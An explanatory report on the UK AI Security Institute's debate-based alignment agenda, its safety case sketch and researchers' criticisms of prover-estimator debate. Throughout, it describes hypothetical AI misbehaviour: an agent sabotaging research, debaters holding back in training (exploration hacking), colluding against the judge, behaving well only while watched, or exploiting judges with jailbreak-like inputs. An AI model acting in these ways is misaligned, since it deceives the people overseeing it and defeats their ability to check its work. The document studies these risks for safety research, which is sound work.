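# Reception and criticism of the UK AI Security Institute's debate-based alignment agenda

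## The agenda and the safety argument it proposed

The debate-based alignment agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a plan for making advanced AI systems safe by training them to argue against each other in front of a judge. It appeared in May 2025, along with a draft of the argument a developer could one day use to show that such training had worked. Researchers outside the institute have since disputed several steps of that argument.

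The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and announced the new name in February 2025 (*The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, by the trade association techUK, 2025). Its Alignment Team works on AI systems that might autonomously act outside human control in ways that lead to egregious harm. The team was still new in April 2025, when one of its members presented its plans in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025).

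The alignment chapter of the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, released on 6 May, starts from the premise that nobody knows a reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable AI system from getting round safeguards and causing harm. The team explained its thinking at greater length the next day in an Alignment Forum post, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) then set out a draft of the safety argument. The paper's last author, Geoffrey Irving, served AISI as research director and then chief scientist, and had helped to invent the debate method at OpenAI seven years earlier.

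A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers in nuclear power and aviation already write them, typically before a major decision. A safety case sketch is a draft with the gaps left open. The Alignment Team wanted the gaps as much as the argument because each one marks a research problem, and the team hoped to hand many of these to specialists in fields such as complexity theory, with grants for some. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute started a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived in 2024 and later split it up. Earlier sketches dealt with systems too weak to cause the harm in question, or with controls that would contain a system. Buhl and her co-authors wrote the first detailed sketch arguing that a system capable of the harm would not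 try to cause it. It was also the first to use theory about training as its central evidence, with test results in a supporting role.

### Scalable oversight and the debate game

Developers train today's language models partly by having people rate outputs and rewarding the models for outputs that are rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. There are others they cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the judge to find without help. Scalable oversight refers to methods of judging AI outputs that people cannot efficiently check unaided, and debate is one such method.

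In the basic game, two AI systems receive the same question and each gives an answer. Their answers may be the same, since neither has to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the debater who said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and the judge's verdicts serve as the reward in training. After training, a developer can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

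The judge has little work to do because the debaters follow only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, one debater, Alice, says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to back this up with a count for each half of the range, and says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Her opponent, Bob, accepts the first count and challenges the second. Alice splits again, giving one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count. After two more splits Alice must defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. The judge has checked a few sums and a single number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the same procedure takes thirty splits, and the judge still tests only one number at the end.

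If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The hope behind debate is that this holds well beyond arithmetic, or, as "AI safety via debate" (2018) puts it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealised version of debate, in which an algorithm H replaces the human judge. H runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and returns 1 or 0. With a single answer x to a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) = 1?", the class called NP. If an opponent replies with y, the question becomes whether there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question,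 debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported one modest machine experiment. An image classifier was trained to recognise handwritten digits from six bright pixels chosen at random, and reached 59.4% accuracy. It then judged debates between two agents that saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit won 88.9% of the time when the agent arguing for the false digit had to name it in advance, and 74.4% when it did not. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. Their fuller view of the image was a stand-in for greater intelligence, so the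 experiment did not test how well debate works when the judge has the same facts as the debaters but reasons less well.

### Honesty and the asymptotic guarantee

The team began with honesty for several reasons. Many of the ways a misaligned AI system could cause large-scale harm involve deception, so a superintelligent system that hides safety-relevant facts could hardly be safe. People could also ask an honest system whether a proposed action would do harm, or let it carry out the rest of alignment research without fear of sabotage. The team also thought honesty was more tractable than other goals because it is fairly easy to state precisely and, in some cases, to verify.

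Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses "honesty" in a technical sense, to mean giving correct answers. This is stronger than ordinary honesty, because a sincere researcher can still be wrong. The team acknowledged the difference and listed a formal definition of ordinary honesty among its open problems, hoping that a weaker target would require less of the debate game. This report uses the stronger meaning from here on.

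An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process yields a stated property if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. In AISI's agenda, the condition is that training has converged. Either way, a developer making a safety case also needs evidence that the actual training run, with its finite resources, came close enough to meeting the condition.

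Pfau described the approach as a middle ground between testing existing models, which cannot cover every situation in advance, and proving mathematically that a given model never misbehaves, which seems infeasible. It therefore offers a partial guarantee, usually of correct answers in all but a small fraction ε of cases. The team pointed out that an advanced model might be able to choose which cases fall in that fraction.

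### An AI researcher in a sealed data centre

The sketch concerns a system somewhat but not vastly better than humans, which an AI company uses internally for research and development. One copy is an adviser that answers staff questions and cannot run code. The other is an agent that does research in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, such as how a model that operates a computer should store its working context. The agent then has perhaps 12 hours to use the machines as it likes, to do work that would take humans one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The sketch excludes questions that depend on value judgements.

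An agent in this position could do harm by smuggling out malicious code, escaping, or sabotaging the research. Buhl and colleagues work out a safety argument only for sabotage by the agent; the adviser would need a similar argument. Sabotage includes faking data, running misleading experiments, and planting false claims or bugs in the finished paper. Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates whether the paper is true several times, and the paper has to pass every time.

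### The four claims

The argument has four main claims. The first three are meant to show that the agent errs in at most a small fraction of cases, and the fourth is meant to show that so few errors cannot add up to a disaster.

The first claim is that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, meaning that it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy, however large the change. To defend this, a developer would have to show that models of realistic size can play that well, that further training has stopped bringing gains, and that training stopped at the best play available. For the last step, Buhl and colleagues assume an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward by avoiding certain behaviour so that training will not reinforce it. Without this guarantee,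 a debater might, for instance, never try a good counterargument that it would prefer humans not to know about.

The next claim is that if the debaters play well, meaning near equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of their answers will be wrong. Nobody has an answer key for the questions that matter, so the safety argument compares debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and consult a simulated human judge at the end of each line of argument. In the primes example, this corresponds to testing all the numbers. M would take far too much computation to run.

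This second claim requires two things. First, debate must reach roughly the verdicts that M would reach, which requires a version of the game in which a debater cannot profit from an argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. For this, the safety argument relied on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that was then unpublished, and on the further condition that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims do not change the final verdict. Second, M itself must be right. This requires that truths in the field can be reached by breaking arguments into parts, and that human judges, and the models that imitate them, do not err systematically on the questions they are given.

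The third claim is that the system's behaviour stays similar in use, so that its error rate never rises above ε, a limit slightly higher than ε′. This could fail because new questions may differ from those in training, or because a model might behave well only while it believes it is in training. The proposed remedy is to continue training while the system is in use. Each of the agent's actions is debated, and at short, regular intervals the developers update the model with the same reward as before. This assumes that the updates are frequent enough to reach every running copy before its behaviour can shift far.

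Lastly, it must be enough for the agent to answer correctly most of the time. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a maximally competent saboteur had chosen it, and argue that successful sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. They assume a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of bad actions cannot cause unacceptable harm. The argument also depends on the resets, because an agent that could coordinate across runs could spread its sabotage over many of them.

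### What the authors conceded

Buhl and her co-authors wrote that the safety argument is "not strong with current techniques", and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it. Exploration guarantees did not exist, which they called a major gap. They listed half a dozen ideas for obtaining them and expected that the solution would have to look inside the model as well as at its behaviour. They said their view that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong in the first claim was "mostly a hunch". In their diagram of the argument, the boxes for evidence of this view and of the insensitivity to small errors are empty. They expected good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure.

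According to the team's agenda post, debate should not be expected to converge even to approximate honesty on the theoretical results available in May 2025, because in some versions of the game an honest debater would need intractably more computation than a dishonest one. The whole guarantee therefore depended on the new protocol.

The sketch also leaves out high-stakes uses, where one or a few bad actions could be catastrophic. In such uses, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails with it because retraining would come too late. According to the sketch, the most dangerous superhuman systems would probably fall into this category. It aims to cover an earlier period, in which a company could keep a less extreme system under careful conditions and have it do the alignment research that its successors would require.

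## Whether the debate game rewards true answers

The second claim in Buhl and colleagues' safety argument relied on prover-estimator debate, which Irving and two co-authors published in June 2025, a month after the sketch. They designed it to address a weakness in the original game that experiments with human debaters had revealed.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates in which people took every role. The debaters argued over physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Several dishonest tactics worked at first, such as using an ambiguous phrase and settling on its meaning later. The researchers changed the rules to stop these tactics. To counter ambiguity, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of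 the debate. But they found no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can feasibly locate it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has prime factors, but finding them is vastly harder. A dishonest debater says that it has none, and supports this by claiming that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range this way, and whichever branch the judge follows will almost certainly end in a true statement.

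Barnes and Christiano did not expect this case to defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They saw no similar reply in physics, where they could apparently build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. They also showed how to build one in formal logic. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. Each can be split again in a similar way, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of them false.

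Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones to a judge. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments as trees, one of which had about 30 statements with less than half of the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a statement was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be true, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. They concluded that debate could be trusted only where checking steps at random would also work, which would require the argument to be short or robust enough that only many flaws could make it fail.

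Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out their whole argument in steps that a person can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of this in 2024. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from the same year, argues that the human-readable version may be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

The new protocol gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely her claims are to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described each round as follows:

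1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the next round begins.

In every round, the judge compares Bob's new probabilities with the probability he gave earlier for the claim they are supposed to support. Alice gains if they clash in the direction she predicted, loses if they don't, and gets nothing if she said "about right". In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses accordingly. Each round is worth r times as much as the one before. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

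Under the older rules, the honest opponent had to find the flaw. Under the newer ones, Bob only has to express reasonable doubt about where it might be, and Alice has to find a mistake in his numbers.

### What a lie earns

Brown-Cohen and Irving proved soundness, meaning that a prover gains almost nothing by lying, and completeness, meaning that a prover who tells the truth can win. Both results assume that the judge's verdicts are right.

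Factoring RSA-2048 is an example of how soundness works. Suppose Alice says that the number has no factors and divides the candidates up to its square root into 20 ranges, each equally likely to contain a factor as far as either debater can tell. She claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, so he gives each a probability of 0.95. To gain, Alice would have to know whether 0.95 is too high or too low for a particular range. She doesn't, so on average she gains nothing.

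The proof extends this to any strategy Alice might use. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely, then repeatedly looks for a way Alice could tell his estimates from the truth and corrects them. This takes a limited number of corrections. The resulting Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the factor stays manageable as the argument she has left unstated gets longer.

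The proof shows that a good Bob exists but not how to find him, because the corrections use the true answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find him, and Guan and Hou have since tried this with language models in *When Debate Fails*. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion billion for twenty, so the proof treats q as a small constant.

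In July 2026, the protocol's inventors and three new co-authors revised the paper. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) now adds an opening reward that Alice, the prover, gets when her answer agrees with a random draw from Bob's first estimate. If a truthful prover can secure a reward of v, a prover who answers half the questions correctly can expect at most about half of v, and one who always lies can expect about nothing.

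### When the truth can win

Bob can also lie, for example by giving Alice's true claim a probability near zero. He then either keeps lying until the judge catches him in the last round, or returns to the truth earlier and gives probabilities that contradict his old ones. In either case, Alice collects her reward in that round. Since r is greater than 2, this reward is larger than everything she can have lost before.

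Bob's best hope is to move from his false claim back to the truth so gradually that no single disagreement is worth much. For example, if a proof has 20 true steps and Bob gives each a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole proof falls to 0.95^20, or about 0.36, assuming the doubts are independent. An error of 0.05 on each step thus lets him tell a large lie about the conclusion. But if the conclusion needs only a majority of 21 independent pieces of evidence, and he gives each piece a probability of 0.95, the chance that 11 or more are wrong is about one in a billion, so the conclusion's probability barely changes.

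An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims do not change the verdict on its main claim. The majority is stable in this sense, but the proof is not. In the 2025 version, r, the ratio of each round's value to that of the round before, had to be at least 1/ε, where ε is the error per subclaim that the argument can tolerate. For ε = 0.05, r had to be at least 20.

Three new authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed an error in the original paper's main theorem. The original definition of stability used the probability of each step given the answers to other steps (its conditional probability), while the corrected one uses the probability of each step taken alone (its marginal probability). The difference matters because Bob's doubts need not be independent. He can say that exactly one of the 20 steps is false and that it is equally likely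 to be any of them. Each step then still has a probability of 0.95, but the conclusion has a probability of 0, instead of the 0.36 it would have if his doubts were independent. An honest Bob gave these same probabilities for the 20 ranges of RSA-2048, where Alice was lying.

The revised definition has a single parameter, ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε. For the 20-step proof, ρ is 20. For the majority of 21, when all 21 pieces are sound, ρ is 21/11, or about 1.9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

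Rewards now grow by a factor of ρ per round, which lets even a fragile argument win in principle. But the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal is on the order of ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the argument. Three levels of 20-step proofs contain 8,000 basic steps and need about 8,000 debates, which is no better than having the debaters pick steps at random. Three levels of 21-piece majorities contain slightly more pieces, 9,261, but need only about seven debates. Repeatedly splitting a 20-step proof into halves does not help, because it lowers ρ to 2 but takes five levels, so the proof needs about 32 debates instead of 20.

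Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". This is true of soundness, since a prover does not gain by lying even when an argument is unstable. However, the AISI sketch also needs a trained system to be right most of the time, and a prover has little reason to tell the truth if the truth cannot win. The theorem that guarantees mostly correct answers therefore uses both results, and its conditions are strict. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires the prover to know all the relevant answers, and have a stable argument, on all but about one question in 200,000. A developer could at least detect failed training, because the prover's average reward would be below a known threshold.

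The theorem also concerns equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was "really impressed by the technical work". She called it a big accomplishment to formalise the problem in a way that allowed meaningful proofs, but did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She thought the post's discussion was fine but found the paper's title "a bit misleading", and believed the authors were going to change it in the next version.

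Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, asked Barnes why. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case the paper should still be news to most people who knew of the problem. Or she might have thought the proof that a small enough Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that the protocol did not solve the examples in the original post, and that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. She said that she and Christiano had posed the task of telling certain honest arguments from dishonest obfuscated ones, and that anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

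The revised paper supports her on this point. It concedes that the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when they are unstable, and that it errs on the side of rejecting both. The protocol would reject arguments like the long honest ones in the physics debates, which an error in any one of many steps could undermine. The July 2026 version thanks Barnes for "good probing on the stability requirement" but keeps the same title. Its abstract says that the protocol mitigates the problem "under certain stability assumptions", while the discussion section still says that the protocol circumvents it.

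Barnes saw two hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because a short, stable argument usually exists for whatever the debaters know. She thought counterexamples to the second explanation were easy to give, though perhaps rare, and allowed that her own honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The other hope is a protocol that can detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would know where to look for a flaw. For example, a mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even when a full proof would be long. Prover-estimator debate does not reward this kind of knowledge.

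She was more interested in experiments than in more pure theory, though she thought work combining the two could help. She wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with the question, and a demanding test: "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability". Experimenters often test instead whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That comparison requires many examples, so each has to be inexpensive and shallow.

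Irving agreed with her first comment. He said that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that AISI hoped to see more studies with human participants and better datasets. Pfau suggested a dataset in which the debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge could not see, and argue over whether it used a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau added that it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

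### A flaw that only the prover can find

A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the proof rules this out by giving both debaters the same set of heuristics, which in practice means they are the same model or similar ones. When Gurkenglas said that the post did not mention this, Irving admitted that the authors had not spelled it out because they had taken it for granted for years. He thought Alice should not be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can read her thoughts or her context. The result does not hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model, and some condition of the form "B knows what A knows" is necessary.

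The assumption that the debaters have equal ability is a serious restriction, because soundness depends on it completely. If Alice knew which range contained a factor of RSA-2048, she could choose a different one, say that Bob's estimate of 0.95 was too low, and be right every time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls the assumption possibly unrealistic and therefore studies proofs in which a single AI has to convince the judge. The assumption is less of a problem for the AISI sketch than it would be for other uses of debate, because the sketch's debaters can be copies of one model. A developer would still have to show that training the copies for different roles had not given Alice knowledge that Bob lacked.

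### Evidence that only looks independent

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving also gave a general way to obtain stable arguments. If every basic claim has enough independent pieces of evidence, the prover can take the majority result for each claim and build the argument on those results, which resist small errors. They acknowledged that someone must have reason to believe the evidence is independent, and asked whether a human judge with three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

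*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post from 2026, examines what happens when the evidence is not independent. Its author does not work on debate and had not had the argument checked by anyone who does, but presents it as a formal treatment of a problem the paper had left open. In the post's example, all the pieces of evidence share a blind spot, such as a common source, so they are all wrong together. The majority is then wrong as often as any single piece, no matter how many pieces there are. Someone checking one piece would not notice the problem, because its error rate would be the usual one.

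The post's calculation is correct. If 21 pieces share a blind spot and are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority fails 5% of the time, compared with about one time in a billion if their errors were independent. But the post is wrong to call this the worst case. A blind spot that affects a random 11 of the 21 pieces, just enough for a majority, can make the vote fail about 9.5% of the time while each piece is still wrong only 5% of the time.

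The post describes correlated evidence as something a dishonest prover can exploit. But soundness does not depend on stability, so within the protocol correlation first harms the honest prover, who can no longer be sure that her collection of evidence is stable enough to win.

The July 2026 revision dropped the majority-vote theorem. Its new definition of stability already allows for correlated errors, since the 9.5% is 5% multiplied by the majority's ρ of 1.9. But without the theorem, the paper no longer has a general argument that stable arguments exist wherever independent evidence is plentiful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead offer what they call an optimistic hope that the questions that matter divide into those that depend on every detail, like mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, like much of empirical science. Debaters could then submit the mathematics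 to a proof checker such as Lean and debate the rest.

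## Whether training, human judges and deployment would meet the assumptions

The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that the debaters play well and the judge is right. To use the safety argument, a developer would have to train debaters to play that well, find judges who make few enough mistakes, and run the system where its remaining errors do little harm. Most published objections to these steps are comments on the version of the sketch that UK AISI posted on the forum LessWrong.

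### Debaters that hold back

In exploration hacking, a model avoids rewarded behaviour so that training doesn't reinforce it. One commenter thought developers could probably handle particular cases of this at particular levels of capability. But the sketch's guarantee needs a solution for every case, and the commenter argued that finding one would involve most of the difficulty of alignment.

Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but would never guess. Training cannot reward the model for revealing the password if it never does so. A complete solution to exploration hacking would have to make the model reveal it anyway. According to the commenter, this requires making the AI try to give people any knowledge they can verify, which is not obviously easier than aligning it. Even a willing model might struggle, because it might have to translate its knowledge into human concepts.

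Buhl and colleagues chose this target because they thought it better defined than the alternatives. Scheming is a fuzzy notion that a developer would have to define before trying to detect it. If the reward is mostly trustworthy, the developer only has to show that the model is not passing up much of it. They suggest drawing many answers from a trusted model and using the best to estimate how much a model should be able to gain by exploring. They also suggest freezing Alice, the prover, and continuing to train Bob, the estimator, against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back.

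Neither test is likely to find the password. If it has ten digits, a million different guesses have a one in 10,000 chance of including it. Training Bob further reveals nothing if Bob is also holding back. Defining the problem precisely makes it easier to study, but doesn't necessarily help solve it. The objection is weaker in the sketch's setting, where the knowledge that matters is mostly about flaws in a research paper. A debater is much more likely to find a mislabelled data file by chance than a password. How much this helps is unclear, and Buhl and her co-authors wrote that they knew very little about how serious exploration hacking is.

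Another commenter, a self-described non-specialist, compared the debaters to two prisoners whom a dictator forces to argue in front of a third, and suggested that the prisoners might do better by escaping together. Marie Buhl, the sketch's lead author, replied that she was "definitely also worried" about debaters colluding to deceive the judge. A debater that keeps quiet about a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out, so evidence that debaters have no such reward left to gain would also be evidence against collusion. She added that nobody yet knew whether any of the proposed ways to get this evidence would work.

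Collusion with the judge is harder to rule out. A judge that colluded with the debaters would give the wrong rewards, and the debaters would lose nothing by colluding. Buhl said the sketch did not address this much. She thought the same approach could work in principle if it were applied to the judge's own training, where the reward comes from matching real people's verdicts. She also expected the judge to be a much weaker model, perhaps too weak for exploration hacking.

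### Debaters that fail to learn

Training could fall short even if no model holds anything back. With 20 subclaims at each of five levels, a single tree of possible arguments has 3.2 million end points, and the commenter who raised the password problem doubted that training could explore a tree that large well enough. It would also be unclear when to stop training. The sketch treats shrinking gains from training as evidence that the debaters have settled into a stable way of playing. The commenter expected that more training would always make them somewhat better, so a developer would need another way to tell when they are skilled enough to draw out what the model already knows.

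Buhl and colleagues had only weak evidence that training could produce good play in a realistic time. Computers can quickly find good play in games small enough to list every situation in a table, but debate in ordinary language has too many situations to list. They also suspected that knowledge a model picks up from many examples may be hard to turn into a step-by-step argument.

Guan and Hou, both at Harvard, tried to train language models on the protocol and reported the results at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Two stronger commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaims. Training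 lasted up to 100 rounds. The protocol's inventors recommend that the estimator learn faster than the prover, so Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round and the prover only every fifth round.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the starting model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator put every probability near 0.5, although it had the passage in its prompt.

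Guan and Hou diagnose a mismatch between game theory and gradient-based training, which changes a model in small steps towards higher reward. They argue that a game can have a good equilibrium that such training does not reach. They call the failures structural and say scale does not explain them. But they also name small models and shallow debates as likely causes, and write that the results do not refute the protocol.

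The more cautious reading fits the data better. The prover hardly changed in 20 updates, so the experiment cannot show where the game's incentives lead. It is hard to see how the prover could have converged on strategies that exploit the estimator, as Guan and Hou write in the abstract. Their game also differed from the one in the proofs, where the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. They instead trained the estimator on the correct verdict for each subclaim. This should have made learning easier, but nobody has such verdicts for the questions debate is meant to settle. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they give no accuracy figures for the two methods they had planned as comparisons, ordinary debate and a single model answering directly. The experiment does show that the incentives can matter only if the prover can split a claim sensibly and the estimator can assess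 the parts.

### Judges on unfamiliar questions

Well-trained debaters would at best reproduce the verdicts of M, a hypothetical procedure that puts every line of argument to simulated human judges. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, feared that debate could push these judges, gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose, onto questions unlike any they had faced. People can handle very new questions by doing philosophy, but this is slow and may be hard to teach through machine learning.

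Buhl pointed out that the sketch keeps the questions asked in deployment similar to those in training and could also keep training the simulated judges. Dai answered that problems could begin during training. A real person might give a confused answer to a new kind of question, or need a long time to think. A debater might also find a strange input that works on a person the way a jailbreak works on a language model.

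Geoffrey Irving broadly agreed with these concerns. He planned to assume that people are mostly right about the questions they normally meet, and to look for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from these. He also suggested replacing some human judgements with formal specifications, which people could check while the questions were still familiar. But he conceded that if people need AI advice on questions that are too strange, and the debaters cannot build up to them from familiar ones, the method will not be competitive, meaning that it will be less useful than AI systems built without such limits.

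Dai said this was exactly his concern, and that the word "competitiveness" did not appear in the post. He did not think formalisation would make the method work, because philosophers cannot quickly become confident that a formal theory is right. Theories of rational decision and of ideal inductive reasoning had looked good at first but turned out to have flaws.

Irving replied that these theories had stood the test of time as Newtonian physics has, which is wrong but works across a large domain. Dai asked what would happen if people built an AI on debate and had it answer every physics question with Newton's laws. He thought the result would be disastrous, especially with adversaries around. Irving answered that people can know where a theory stops working without knowing its successor. Debaters could then argue that a question falls outside the range where the theory has been tested, and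 the system would decline to answer. This limits what people can get from the AI, which may know a better theory that they cannot use. Irving acknowledged that the limit is acceptable only if perfect solutions are not required, for example because several AIs are competing.

Irving's analogy depends on knowing where a theory stops working. Physicists knew the speeds and sizes at which they had tested Newton's laws. In decision theory, Irving could point to particular games in which the older theories fail, but a list of known failures does not show where a theory is safe to use. A dishonest debater would have an incentive to look for a failure that is not yet on the list. Dai thought decision theory was in a much more confusing state than Irving suggested.

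Another participant thought Dai's concern was largely separate from whether debate works. In their view, some questions, both technical and philosophical, have true answers that take a lot of work to find. Others, including much of ethics and decision theory, have no such answer and call for moral deliberation. The sketch excludes questions that depend on value judgements, which removes part of the problem. But one commenter expected that most of the important questions people would ask a safe AI would be forecasts, such as whether deploying its successor would be good for the world, and could not see how a debate could come close to proving an answer to such a question.

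### What a judge can do with one subclaim

Charlie Steiner asked why developers could not have people supervise the model directly if the sketch assumes good human input. Buhl replied that debate shows people criticisms they could not have come up with but can still evaluate. She added that people judge only a single subclaim, after the debaters have worked out where the dispute should be decided, and that a small question is probably easier than a large one. She therefore expected good human input to be available for more questions with debate than without it.

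Because the judge sees so little of the argument, a dishonest debater can use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, so that each subclaim looks true but the argument is invalid. Buhl and colleagues say that cross-examination, in which a debater questions an opponent about other parts of the argument, can catch this, but that prover-estimator debate does not. They hoped that a later protocol would combine the two methods.

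Evidence on how people use AI help gives some reason to doubt Buhl's first point. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran two experiments on simple oversight protocols and found no overall advantage for either. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong, both with and without the protocol under test. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work in which a simple protocol had seemed to help, and suggest that people had probably done well partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. That strategy offers no real oversight of a model that knows more than its judges.

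These protocols were much simpler than the one in the sketch, and Recchia and colleagues say that little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight in general. Debate rewards one side for attacking a wrong answer, which might counter the tendency to confirm it. Still, the sketch cannot handle an error that grows with research, because a shared tendency to believe the system does not average out over training as random errors do.

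### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving's idea of reporting uncertainty became a proposal in UK AISI's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of all the questions a judge might face, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. If neither a claim nor its denial has such an argument, the judges' answers do not settle the matter, and the system should report uncertainty.

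If there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can mark ten. He can defeat an argument that rests on one judgement by marking that question. He can't defeat an argument that rests on a majority of 21, because he can reverse only ten of those judgements and Alice still wins by eleven to ten. But with a million questions, he can mark 10,000, more than enough to reverse all 21.

A commenter raised this problem with a more abstract example, a debate about whether a certain computer program ever stops running. The answers relevant to one program are such a tiny share of all possible answers that Bob could rewrite them all. The objection assumes that Bob sees the main question before choosing what to mark, which the procedure in the post seems to allow.

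The human error rate also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer almost every debate into that 1%. AISI acknowledges in its post that a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not make the system safe. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually raise, but they would then have to assume that people are reliable on those stranger questions, which Dai doubted.

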